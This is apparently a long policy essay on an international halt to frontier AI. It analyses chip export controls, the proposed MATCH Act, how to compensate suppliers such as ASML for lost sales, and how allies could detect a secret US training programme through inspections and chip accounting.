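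In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry as well as from partners and allies, so it is hard to say how much influence the allies had. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule, and President Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing chip deals that the rule would have complicated. The 100,000 chips a year intended for G42, the UAE's national AI champion, were twice the rule's basic allowance for the whole country over three years.

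The rule would have limited how many chips any one host could accumulate and rewarded hosts that protected them, which are sensible aims that a halt coalition would share. But it would have been easier to defend if Poland had known what it had to do to move up a tier. A coalition could rank data centres by their security and inspection arrangements, and let any member's data centre qualify.

### Chips rented from another country

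Most of the AI Diffusion Rule formally remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department rescinded it and introduced controls on remote access. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. The department's export-control bureau said the new rule should stop such rentals from circumventing the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule applies above 12 million in total processing performance, a measure used in American export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, so a threshold acceptable for trade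 controls would be much too high for a strict halt.

Operators must count linked data centres together, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between sites. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Morrison Foerster call some of the department's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies have until 19 January to comment.

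The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of smuggling. It generally exempts companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. American officials may find their own companies easier to supervise, but the exemption lets an American cloud company in Malaysia buy chips more easily than its Malaysian competitor.

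A halt coalition could use much of this system, since the rule requires suppliers and operators to ask who is using the chips. The coalition would also have to ask what those users are training, because a German or American company above the limit would be as much of a problem as a Chinese one.

### The MATCH Act

The sharpest dispute of 2026 is over the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April. Most press accounts describe a version that would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies.

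A House version from April, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets a longer timetable. Officials would have 90 days to identify the most important equipment and Chinese factories, and would negotiate with allies from the start. After 240 days they would have to certify that every ally had adopted equivalent controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not. The commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, after weighing the risk that China would use the delay to stockpile.

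For sales to the listed factories, the House version covers foreign equipment with any controlled American content. The United States could lift its controls for an ally that complied later, but would restore them within 60 days if officials found that the ally had weakened its own controls. The act would expire after five years.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far". If Congress passed it, he would ask the American administration not to enforce it, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. His first aim was to keep it out of the defence bill that Congress passes every year, where it would be much harder to stop. He called this "our main priority" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026).

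Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. As in 1982, several governments united against an American threat to foreign companies.

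The campaign may have gained some time. In early December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. But on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the new year. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington that week to argue against it.

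### Profiting from delay, or from American licences

American supporters of the bill complain that allies have profited from controls that American toolmakers had to obey. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that gaps in Dutch and Japanese rules let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines. The chipmakers can make advanced processors with these machines, without EUV, by printing each layer in several passes.

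Šefčovič replied that European controls were effective and that there was no "leakage". He seems to mean that Europe enforces its existing rules, while the Americans object to sales that those rules allow, so both sides could be right. The American complaint has a lot of factual support. ASML's Chinese sales more than tripled in two years, and SMIC has made AI processors with DUV machines. An accusation of bad faith is harder to support, because the Netherlands had never agreed to stop all of these exports.

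The allies complain in turn that the United States grants its own companies exceptions. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth about $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei and $42 billion for suppliers of SMIC, while ASML could not deliver its EUV machine to China. These figures are the maximum sales permitted, and actual sales may have been much smaller. Faisal notes that Washington has more recently been allowing Nvidia to sell H200 processors to China case by case. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines to keep China from making chips when an American company is allowed to sell China better ones.

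The wording of the MATCH Act also gives the allies some reason to suspect commercial motives. The House version forbids using the deadline extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies from allied supplier countries, which an ally could read as a promise to keep American toolmakers ahead. But it also tells officials to control American equipment, and a rule that binds only American firms would mostly move the business elsewhere.

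ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues instead that stopping sales would push Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and China was already trying to replace foreign equipment. But even if the controls work over three years, he may be right over ten. A halt coalition could accept that trade-off more easily if it needed only a few years to reach a deal with China than if it expected to maintain the controls indefinitely.

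### What moved the governments

Fear of China's military probably helped in 2019, when only one machine, with obvious strategic value, was at issue, but it explains the later steps less well. The Netherlands and Japan could have restricted DUV equipment on their own at any time, but did so only after the United States had acted and asked them to.

Washington did not pay the Netherlands or Japan for lost sales, so money explains little of their cooperation. Under the House version of the MATCH Act, officials would report what further incentives allies would need, but the bill provides none. The main benefit on offer to the two countries was control over their own licensing. This appealed to the Dutch government as long as it could choose a narrower rule than Washington's, and would appeal less if it had to copy the American rule exactly.

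Governments also had to consider how China would respond. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, Beijing announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. The United States was probably the main target, but European and Japanese buyers needed the metals too. If a coalition compensated its members only for lost sales, they would have to bear the losses from this kind of retaliation themselves.

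Dependence on American technology is the most convincing explanation for why the allies complied despite these costs. ASML gets the light sources for its machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. The House version lists deep ultraviolet light sources among the components officials should examine, and would let officials control foreign machines indirectly by restricting what buyers may do with American parts. Even if the Netherlands refused to adopt a new rule, ASML could not quickly replace Cymer.

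That leverage is strong enough to win narrow concessions, but a halt would require much larger ones. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, and a halt would also cut the company's orders from Taiwan and South Korea. If American officials relied on threats to win the larger concessions, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have a strong reason to spend the years of the halt replacing their American parts.

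## Compensating members for lost revenue

Washington could pay its allies for those larger concessions instead of using threats to get them, provided they could all agree on how much revenue the allies had lost.

Existing proposals barely address compensation for lost revenue. MIRI would share monitoring costs with lower-income members and pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would also make those developers more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. MIRI names no sum, and few halt proposals set a budget. MIRI's cost-sharing is meant for poorer countries, but the largest compensation claims would probably come from rich supplier countries such as South Korea and the Netherlands.

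### Which losses count

Suppose a supplier sells $30 billion of equipment a year. AI accounts for 40 per cent of that, or $12 billion, and a halt removes 70 per cent of the AI part. The supplier loses $8.4 billion in sales. At a gross margin of 50 per cent it loses only $4.2 billion in gross profit, because it no longer pays for the parts and labour that would have gone into the missing machines. (These numbers are invented.)

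If the coalition paid for lost sales, the supplier would receive twice what it had lost. The coalition would also pay for some goods twice, because a company that had expected to sell the supplier $1 billion of mirrors would claim for them even though the supplier's $8.4 billion already includes their cost. Gross profit is a better measure, since each company would claim only what it would have kept.

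Other losses overlap in similar ways:

- **Tax.** At a 25 per cent rate, the government loses about $1 billion in tax on the missing profit. But if it taxes the compensation as ordinary income, it gets the money back and has nothing to claim.
- **Sunk investment.** The owner of a data centre in Abu Dhabi expected future profits to repay the cost of building it. The coalition should pay for the unrecovered cost or the lost profits, but not both. The cost is easier to check because there are invoices for it.
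- **Jobs.** Gross profit leaves out the wages of people the supplier lays off, so the coalition could pay for retraining and temporary support separately.

Governments have tended to compensate for costs rather than lost profits. The Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries help poorer ones comply with the Montreal Protocol, pays only "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. A chemical company can show such costs when it converts a factory. Under a halt, ASML would have few, because it would mostly sell fewer machines. It would therefore receive almost nothing under the Fund's rule.

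### What would the supplier have earned?

The figure of $4.2 billion assumes that AI sales would have stayed level. If the supplier says they would have grown by 20 per cent a year, its claim after three years is 4.2 × 1.2³, or about $7.3 billion a year. At 36 per cent, roughly ASML's growth in 2026, the claim is $10.6 billion a year.

Even the $7.3 billion assumes that the AI sales that survive the halt grow at 20 per cent too. If they stay at $3.6 billion, the shortfall against the forecast is $17.1 billion in sales and $8.6 billion in profit. The same supplier can therefore defend a claim of either $4.2 billion or $8.6 billion, and it knows far more about its order book than the officials who must choose between the two figures.

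The coalition could base compensation on average revenue over the three years before anyone proposed a halt, with no allowance for growth. Nobody could manipulate that baseline afterwards, but it would undercompensate a company whose sales were rising fast. As a compromise, the coalition could count growth only where customers had signed orders before a fixed date.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had a similar argument this year. Their technical panel estimated in the spring that the Fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027–2029. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the panel calculated reductions from each country's official baseline instead of its actual consumption. Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted the panel to use actual consumption, and the American delegate called the panel's scenarios "maximalist".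 China, Indonesia and others wanted donors to meet the estimated need.

allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the panel later lowered its range to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. On 7 November members settled on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The donors agreed to 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate, even though the treaty's own experts, not the countries claiming the money, had made it.

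New contributions will fall by nearly a third, from $525.6 million in the previous period (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXV/1*) to $360 million over the three years. New Zealand and the United States blamed past overestimates for the unspent money. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argued in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that underspending was a missed opportunity rather than prudence. Both views could be right, but the donors used the surplus to reduce their contributions.

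When many companies have similar claims, an auction can set compensation without the payer knowing how much each company would lose. Germany held one in 2020 to close hard-coal power stations. It offered at most €165,000 per megawatt, and the winning operators accepted about €66,000 on average. A halt coalition could ask data-centre owners to bid for the right to sell it their chips. It could not hold an auction for makers of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because ASML is the only one.

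### Dividing the bill

The earlier estimates for the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan total roughly $70 billion a year in lost sales. At a 50 per cent margin, full compensation would cost about $35 billion a year. The table divides that sum among the United States, the EU and the Gulf states using three possible formulas.

| Payment key | United States | European Union | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
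| GDP | 58%, $20 billion | 38%, $13 billion | 4%, $1.5 billion |
| Past AI income | 90%, $31.5 billion | 8%, $2.8 billion | 2%, $0.7 billion |
| Benefit from safety, counted in lives | 40%, $14 billion | 53%, $18.5 billion | 7%, $2.5 billion |

The GDP shares assume economies of about $32 trillion, $21 trillion and $2.4 trillion. The shares of AI income are a guess because no official figures compare countries, but American companies clearly earn most of that income. The last key uses populations of about 345 million, 450 million and 60 million.

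GDP is the easiest basis for dividing the cost of compensation because the figures are public. A German taxpayer might still ask why Germany should pay 38 cents' worth of a European share for a race that American companies started. Dividing the cost by past AI income would address that complaint, but members would have to decide whose income counted. If sales of chip equipment counted, the Netherlands would have to fund part of the compensation it received.

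Charging members according to how much they benefit from safety sounds fairest, but that benefit is the hardest basis to measure. Europe would owe the most if it were measured in lives, while measuring it by the economic output a catastrophe would destroy would amount to dividing the bill by GDP again. If members paid according to how worried they said they were, every finance ministry would have a reason to understate its concern.

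The Ozone Secretariat's *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026) sets out a formula that the Multilateral Fund already uses to divide contributions among countries. The formula adapts the UN budget scale and caps any one country's share at 22 per cent. The United States pays the full 22 per cent, Japan 12.6 and Germany 10.4, and the EU's members together pay 40.5. South Korea and the Gulf states pay nothing, because the treaty treats them as developing countries. Applied to $35 billion, the formula would charge the United States $7.7 billion and the EU about $14 billion, a split that Congress would like but Europeans probably would not.

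### Cash, purchases and promises

Cash is the simplest form of payment, and the easiest for a payer to stop. A purchase guarantee, in which the coalition promises to buy a minimum number of machines, would keep factories and their suppliers working. But replacing the hypothetical supplier's lost sales this way would cost $8.4 billion a year, compared with $4.2 billion in cash, and would produce more of the machines the coalition is trying to limit. Guaranteed orders make more sense for maintenance, or for equipment that makes only ordinary chips.

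Buying chips from data-centre owners would compensate them and make the halt safer. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying the 100,000 chips planned for G42 each year would cost about $3.1 billion. Newer chips would cost more. The coalition would have to fix the price before announcing a halt, because the announcement would change the chips' value.

Access to permitted AI is cheap to provide and valuable to countries that mainly use AI, but it would not replace ASML's profits. Taiwan might value a security guarantee more than any sum of money. The guarantee would require little of the United States in a normal year but an enormous amount if Taiwan were attacked, so Taiwan would have to judge whether a future president would honour it.

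Payments also need an end date. The coalition might cover all the loss in the first year, 80 per cent in the second, and so on down to 20 per cent in the fifth, while engineers and factories moved to other work. The supplier would receive $12.6 billion in total on the level baseline, or $21.8 billion if the coalition accepted the $7.3 billion claim for every year.

By year six, the supplier may have adjusted to the lost revenue, but a forbidden buyer will still offer a high price for a machine, and the government will have no more payments to lose. The coalition should probably keep making a smaller payment for as long as the halt lasts, releasing it each year only after inspectors have confirmed that year's compliance.

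### The Multilateral Fund's record

The Multilateral Fund is the best evidence that paying for restraint can work. Since 1991 it has approved $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That is a small sum for the chip industry, since the hypothetical supplier's smallest claim would come to nearly as much in a single year.

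The Fund has also dealt with a dominant supplier. In 2013 China made 92 per cent of the developing world's HCFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). The Fund offered China up to $380 million, including $95 million for the first stage, to end production for controlled uses by 2030. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* gives the total as $385 million. China had to dismantle production lines that made only HCFCs for those uses, and factories that took the money could not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals.

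The deal also paid China to retire idle capacity, since an idle factory can restart. For the same reason, a halt coalition might want to buy a lithography machine that had stood unused since the halt began.

Under an earlier programme, China closed its capacity to make CFCs and halons, two older groups of ozone-depleting chemicals, nearly three years ahead of schedule, according to the World Bank (2013), which manages projects for the Fund. But in 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Paying to close the known factories had not stopped someone from making the chemical elsewhere. Air samples revealed the breach, but a secret training run would leave no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

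### Who paid for the Mistral warships

France once gave up a large export order under pressure from its allies. In 2011 it agreed to build two Mistral-class helicopter carriers for Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and other EU members pressed President Hollande to suspend the sale, although sanctions did not cover the contract (DW, *France agrees to refund Russia for warships*). Hollande cancelled the sale in 2015.

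France repaid Russia €949.75 million (SLDinfo, *The French Mistral*, 2023) and then sold both ships to Egypt for €950 million (Reuters, *Scrapped Russian arms deal to cost France up to 185 million pounds*, 2015). France still lost money, because Russia had paid only part of its agreed price, which was higher than Egypt's.

The French Senate expected the state to lose €200–250 million and French companies, mainly the shipbuilder DCNS, to lose about €150 million. SLDinfo reports that France's national audit office later put the total cost to the country at €409 million. The companies had export insurance through Coface, which then ran the scheme for the state, so taxpayers backed much of the payout. The government refused to cover some of the companies' losses, including their expected profit. Russia committed to compensating its own companies, according to the French National Assembly.

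None of the allies who had wanted the sale stopped helped pay this cost. France could bear it because it was modest and happened once, and because Egypt wanted the ships. ASML could not count on finding replacement buyers, because a halt would cut orders from its other customers too.

### Promises that fell short

Article 50 of the UN Charter covers nearly the same problem. It gives a state that suffers "special economic problems" because of Security Council sanctions the right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to money.

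After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, 21 states, including Jordan, India and Bulgaria, asked for help under Article 50 of the UN Charter, putting their combined losses at more than $30 billion. A Council committee appealed to other governments and international agencies on their behalf, but it had no fund, and in March 1991 the 21 states complained that the response had fallen far short. A separate group of donors organised by the United States promised roughly $15 billion, mostly to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, whose cooperation against Iraq mattered most. Money went more to the countries with bargaining power than to those with the best claims, and the same would probably happen in a halt coalition without a compensation formula.

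A promise to North Korea failed more completely. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States promised to have two safer nuclear power reactors built, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion. Congress disliked the deal and approved too little money for the oil, so shipments often ran late. Builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

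In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Oil shipments soon stopped, and in 2006 the consortium abandoned the reactors after spending about $1.5 billion. Late payment was not the only cause of the collapse, and the plutonium freeze had lasted eight years. But the main reward was due nine years after the freeze began, which gave both sides a long time to doubt each other. Annual payments would be easier to match to annual compliance.

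### When the supplier can name its price

Even an inflated claim may cost the coalition less than losing the supplier. Suppose the other members value the halt at $100 billion a year, and the supplier's departure would raise the chance of its collapse by 10 percentage points. They would then lose an average of $10 billion a year if the supplier left, which is more than a payment of either $4.2 billion or $8.6 billion.

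Unfortunately, the supplier's government can do the same calculation and ask for $9.9 billion. The problem gets worse if several suppliers are each indispensable. Three governments that could each end the halt by refusing might ask for $40 billion apiece. Each demand would look affordable by itself, but the total of $120 billion would exceed what the halt is worth to the members paying for it.

If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all signed on the same day under a common formula, with the same margin, baseline and end date, none could improve its own terms without raising the price of the whole deal. Their dependence on American technology and protection would also limit what they could ask for. A halt coalition would be in a stronger position if members accepted the export rules first and left the sums to a panel. China had already accepted a date for ending HCFC production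 when it bargained with the Fund, so the two sides were arguing only about money. A careful Dutch government, however, would want to see the sums before it signed.

### Paying companies that profited from the race

Many people would object to compensating companies that had helped create the danger. The objection is strongest for frontier developers, whose executives have warned of catastrophe while building the systems that could cause it. These developers could also have the largest claims, since investors have valued them on the assumption of enormous growth. A coalition could reasonably refuse to compensate them and help only their employees, as MIRI suggests.

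Suppliers are less responsible, because they sold lawful equipment that had many other uses. The Montreal Protocol's members paid chemical manufacturers to stop production, which was perhaps unjust but did get factories closed. The coalition could instead pay governments and let them decide how much should reach shareholders. Many shareholders live abroad, and foreign investors own most of TSMC, for example. Planners at the Protocol's Multilateral Fund deduct 15 per cent from funding for manufacturers to allow for foreign ownership. A similar rule for chips would need a much larger deduction.

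### Parliaments and foreign bills

Whatever formula members chose, their legislatures would have to vote for the money, and the American record is poor. In February 2026 the United States paid about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owed the United Nations, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. It had paid nothing in 2025. Congress has also tied contributions to UN reforms, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* explains. If the United States promised the Netherlands annual payments, each one would depend on a new vote.

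Other rich countries are not dependable either. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, raised $50.2 million at November's climate summit against an annual target of at least $300 million, according to EconoTimes' *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31* (2026). Britain and the United States were among the countries that pledged nothing new. Contributions are voluntary, so missing the target broke no promise, but the shortfall is a warning against relying on pledges.

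The Multilateral Fund has done better partly because American companies benefit from it. Countries that receive grants often buy American air conditioners. The United States has provided about a quarter of the Fund's money since 1991, according to *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025). Even so, in 2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel funding for the Protocol. American companies would not benefit in this way from compensation for ASML, so it would lack their support.

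Members could pay several years of compensation into a joint account before suppliers cancel any orders. Alternatively, each government could compensate its own companies, as France did, and the United States could repay allies by lowering tariffs on their other exports, which would avoid cross-border payments.

A levy on income from existing AI models might be easier to defend than either. A halt would protect the companies that own the best models from new competitors, so they could afford to give up part of that income. If they earned $200 billion a year, which is an invented figure, a levy of 17.5 per cent would raise the full $35 billion. Congress would still have to pass the levy over the objections of some of the best-funded lobbyists in Washington.

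## The fear that the United States would continue in secret

A levy might settle who pays, but allies would still have to believe that the United States had stopped developing frontier AI. Any member could cheat in secret, but the United States could do the most with a secret programme and has the most places to hide one.

### Why suspect the leader?

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for every other country, including all of America's allies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a president who wanted a secret project might need the help of only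 one company. The project would not have to be at a famous laboratory, because a lot of computing power serves other customers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out.

American laboratories also keep stronger models than they release. Plan A recommends narrowing the gap between the models available to a company's employees and those available to the public, and even *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which criticizes the plan, supports this. If a halt began tomorrow, allies would not know exactly how capable the most advanced models were. An American company could train a forbidden model and, if someone found it, claim that it dated from before the halt.

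The US government has long run large programmes in secret. It spent more than $100 billion on intelligence in 2024 and publishes only the totals. For the most sensitive defence programmes, the Pentagon may brief just the leaders of a few congressional committees. The order that cut off foreign users in June 2026 also showed allies how little explanation they might get.

The United States would gain more from cheating than Japan or France would, because American companies would begin a secret project already at the frontier. Some Americans already argue for a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, proposes one that includes "an offensive counterintelligence motion that disrupts similar projects by adversaries". This is not government policy, but an ally could wonder whether a halt was an easier way for the United States to disrupt everyone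 else's projects. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog likewise worried that China could sign Plan A, run a covert project, and benefit even if the project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States.

### Why a secret project would be difficult

Thousands of engineers at competing companies know what a large training run looks like. If the US government let one company continue, its rivals would have lost their businesses for nothing and would notice where their best people had gone. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people in secret to build the first atomic bombs, but that was in wartime. Senator Harry Truman dropped an inquiry into one of its plants at the war secretary's request, and learned the details only after he became president. Congressional oversight is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Soviet Union, then an American ally, still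 learned about the bomb through its spies.

A very large project would also need so much electricity that satellites would probably detect it. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers expanding a planned data centre in Texas or Pennsylvania to 7.4 gigawatts. Supplying that much power looks feasible, since the extra power would take about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's, and the government could use emergency production powers to get it.

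A smaller project would be easier to hide. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 200,000 H100s would draw about 280 megawatts, which a cloud company could spread over several existing sites. Outsiders do not have a full list of those sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's public map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's delivered AI computing power in November 2025, though intelligence services presumably know more.

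The last deterrent is that, if allies found out, the United States could lose access to the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories it depends on for advanced chips, and other countries would stop trusting American promises about AI. How much this would worry a president depends partly on what happened when allies caught the United States deceiving them before.

### What governments have hidden, and what they have proved

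The Soviet Union set the worst precedent. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then greatly expanded its germ-weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A democracy would find it harder to keep so many people quiet for so long, but the case shows that a large workforce does not guarantee an early leak.

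The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, but Soviet officials assumed it was cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991. Two decades of real American restraint had not reassured Soviet officials. That restraint was also incomplete, because CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against presidential orders, which a Senate inquiry revealed in 1975.

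American intelligence agencies have deceived allies for decades. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and rigged many of the machines so that the two agencies could read the messages. Customers included NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. The CIA bought out the Germans in the 1990s and kept its stake until 2018. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the National Security Agency had monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The White House said the United States was not monitoring her and would not, but did not deny past monitoring. German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2015 because they could not prove the case in court.

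Although none of this ended an alliance, an American official would probably be wrong to expect allies to forgive a secret AI project. A government that feared superintelligence would see such a project as a threat to its citizens' lives. The spying shows that American agencies will deceive friends for an advantage, but not that the United States would break a treaty under which it had accepted inspections.

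The American record is much better where inspectors could check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and let Moscow's inspectors spend 13 years monitoring what left a rocket plant in Utah. In 2023 it finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under international inspection, after missing two deadlines and spending around $40 billion. Inspectors could count missiles and shells, but counting chips would not be enough, because the same chip can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model.

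### How a halt shortens the warning time

Allies would need to discover a secret US project while they could still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to do so shrinks during a pause between two rival powers, a leader and a follower. In the base case, the follower starts six months behind and cheats.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and reaching a leader that has stopped takes 12 months instead of six. Both countries keep installing chips, which the pause allows. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A project that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap has not changed.

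Whether the remaining time is long enough depends on the inspectors. Let w be the response window, which is the catch-up time minus any delay before the other side can restart its own programme. If inspectors would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m findings per month, they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Each side receives 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 in an open race and 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds in time. A cheat that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race. Complying is then at least as good as cheating when

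m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w.

Inspection reduces each side's payoff by 27m. Neither side will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least the critical value of 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With no delay in restarting, the follower's catch-up time falls below this value at month 18.9. From then on, enough inspection to deter cheating would reduce each side's payoff by more than it gains from the agreement.

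| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Time to respond to a cheating leader, if it shrinks too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 7.02 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 3.86 months |

The exact month matters less than the direction of the result, because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection cost as illustrations. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the other side needs two months to restart, the date moves to month 10.9. Deterrence is also a low standard, since a follower that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

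The last column of the table is the relevant one for suspicion of the United States. The base case assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a cheating leader. If that response time also shrinks, and a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

Chips may accumulate more slowly than the model assumes. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If installed capacity grew at that rate, the same formula would give about month 17 instead of month 12.4. If the coalition allowed no growth in the total stock of chips, the formula would never reach that point.

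The model also leaves out the position of most allies, which, like the Netherlands, have no frontier programme of their own. It relies on the threat to restart such a programme to deter the other side from cheating. These allies would need some other response, which the coalition's penalties would have to provide.

### How long would a hidden project take?

The leader in that model cheats by running a full-speed programme on half its computing power, which nobody could hide for long. Plan A's estimates are more useful for judging a small project. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that inspectors would trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates around a 10 per cent chance that a covert project would overtake top human experts undetected before 2040.

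Those estimates mainly concern China, and the same percentage of American chips is a much larger number. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million in China and about 14 million in the United States, if the two countries' shares of 10 and 72 per cent held then. Hiding 1.5 per cent of the American total would conceal the equivalent of a little over 200,000 H100s, enough to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2026 in less than three weeks. One commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* noted that the American and Chinese governments could probably run covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could.

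A secret project that repeated an old training run would still be far from superintelligence. Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of how much longer it would need. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A secret project with 1.5 per cent of the leader's computing power, all of it spent on research, would start at about a sixth of that speed. It would need about 15 years if it added no chips, but only three and a half if its stock of chips doubled every six months. With 10 per cent of the leader's computing power and no added chips, it would need about six years.

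These figures suggest that allies should worry more about a steady supply of new chips than about a few missing old ones. The allies are well placed to watch that supply because most advanced AI chips still come from Taiwan, although TSMC now makes some in Arizona. The estimate assumes that hidden researchers find no dramatically more efficient method, and counting chips would not help much if they did.

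### Five ways to reassure allies

Allied engineers working inside American data centres could count chips, compare them with delivery records and ask what was behind a locked door. If they could also read the code, they would learn what each cluster was training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that such access can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready. Companies would worry that it could lead to theft. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on a data centre's cables that record only hashes, short fingerprints of the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data and have it checked in a facility designed to keep it confidential.

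Government secrets are a bigger obstacle to inspection. The El Capitan supercomputer in California has more than 40,000 AI-capable chips and simulates nuclear weapons. If each chip is about as fast as an H100, the supercomputer could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about seven hours. The Atomic Energy Act keeps foreign engineers away from most of its work. Britain has a special agreement for sharing nuclear secrets, so British staff might be allowed in where Dutch staff could not, and the other allies would then have to rely on Britain's account. Congress would probably also want the president to be able to refuse inspections, as its law on chemical weapons inspections allows when he decides that one may threaten national security.

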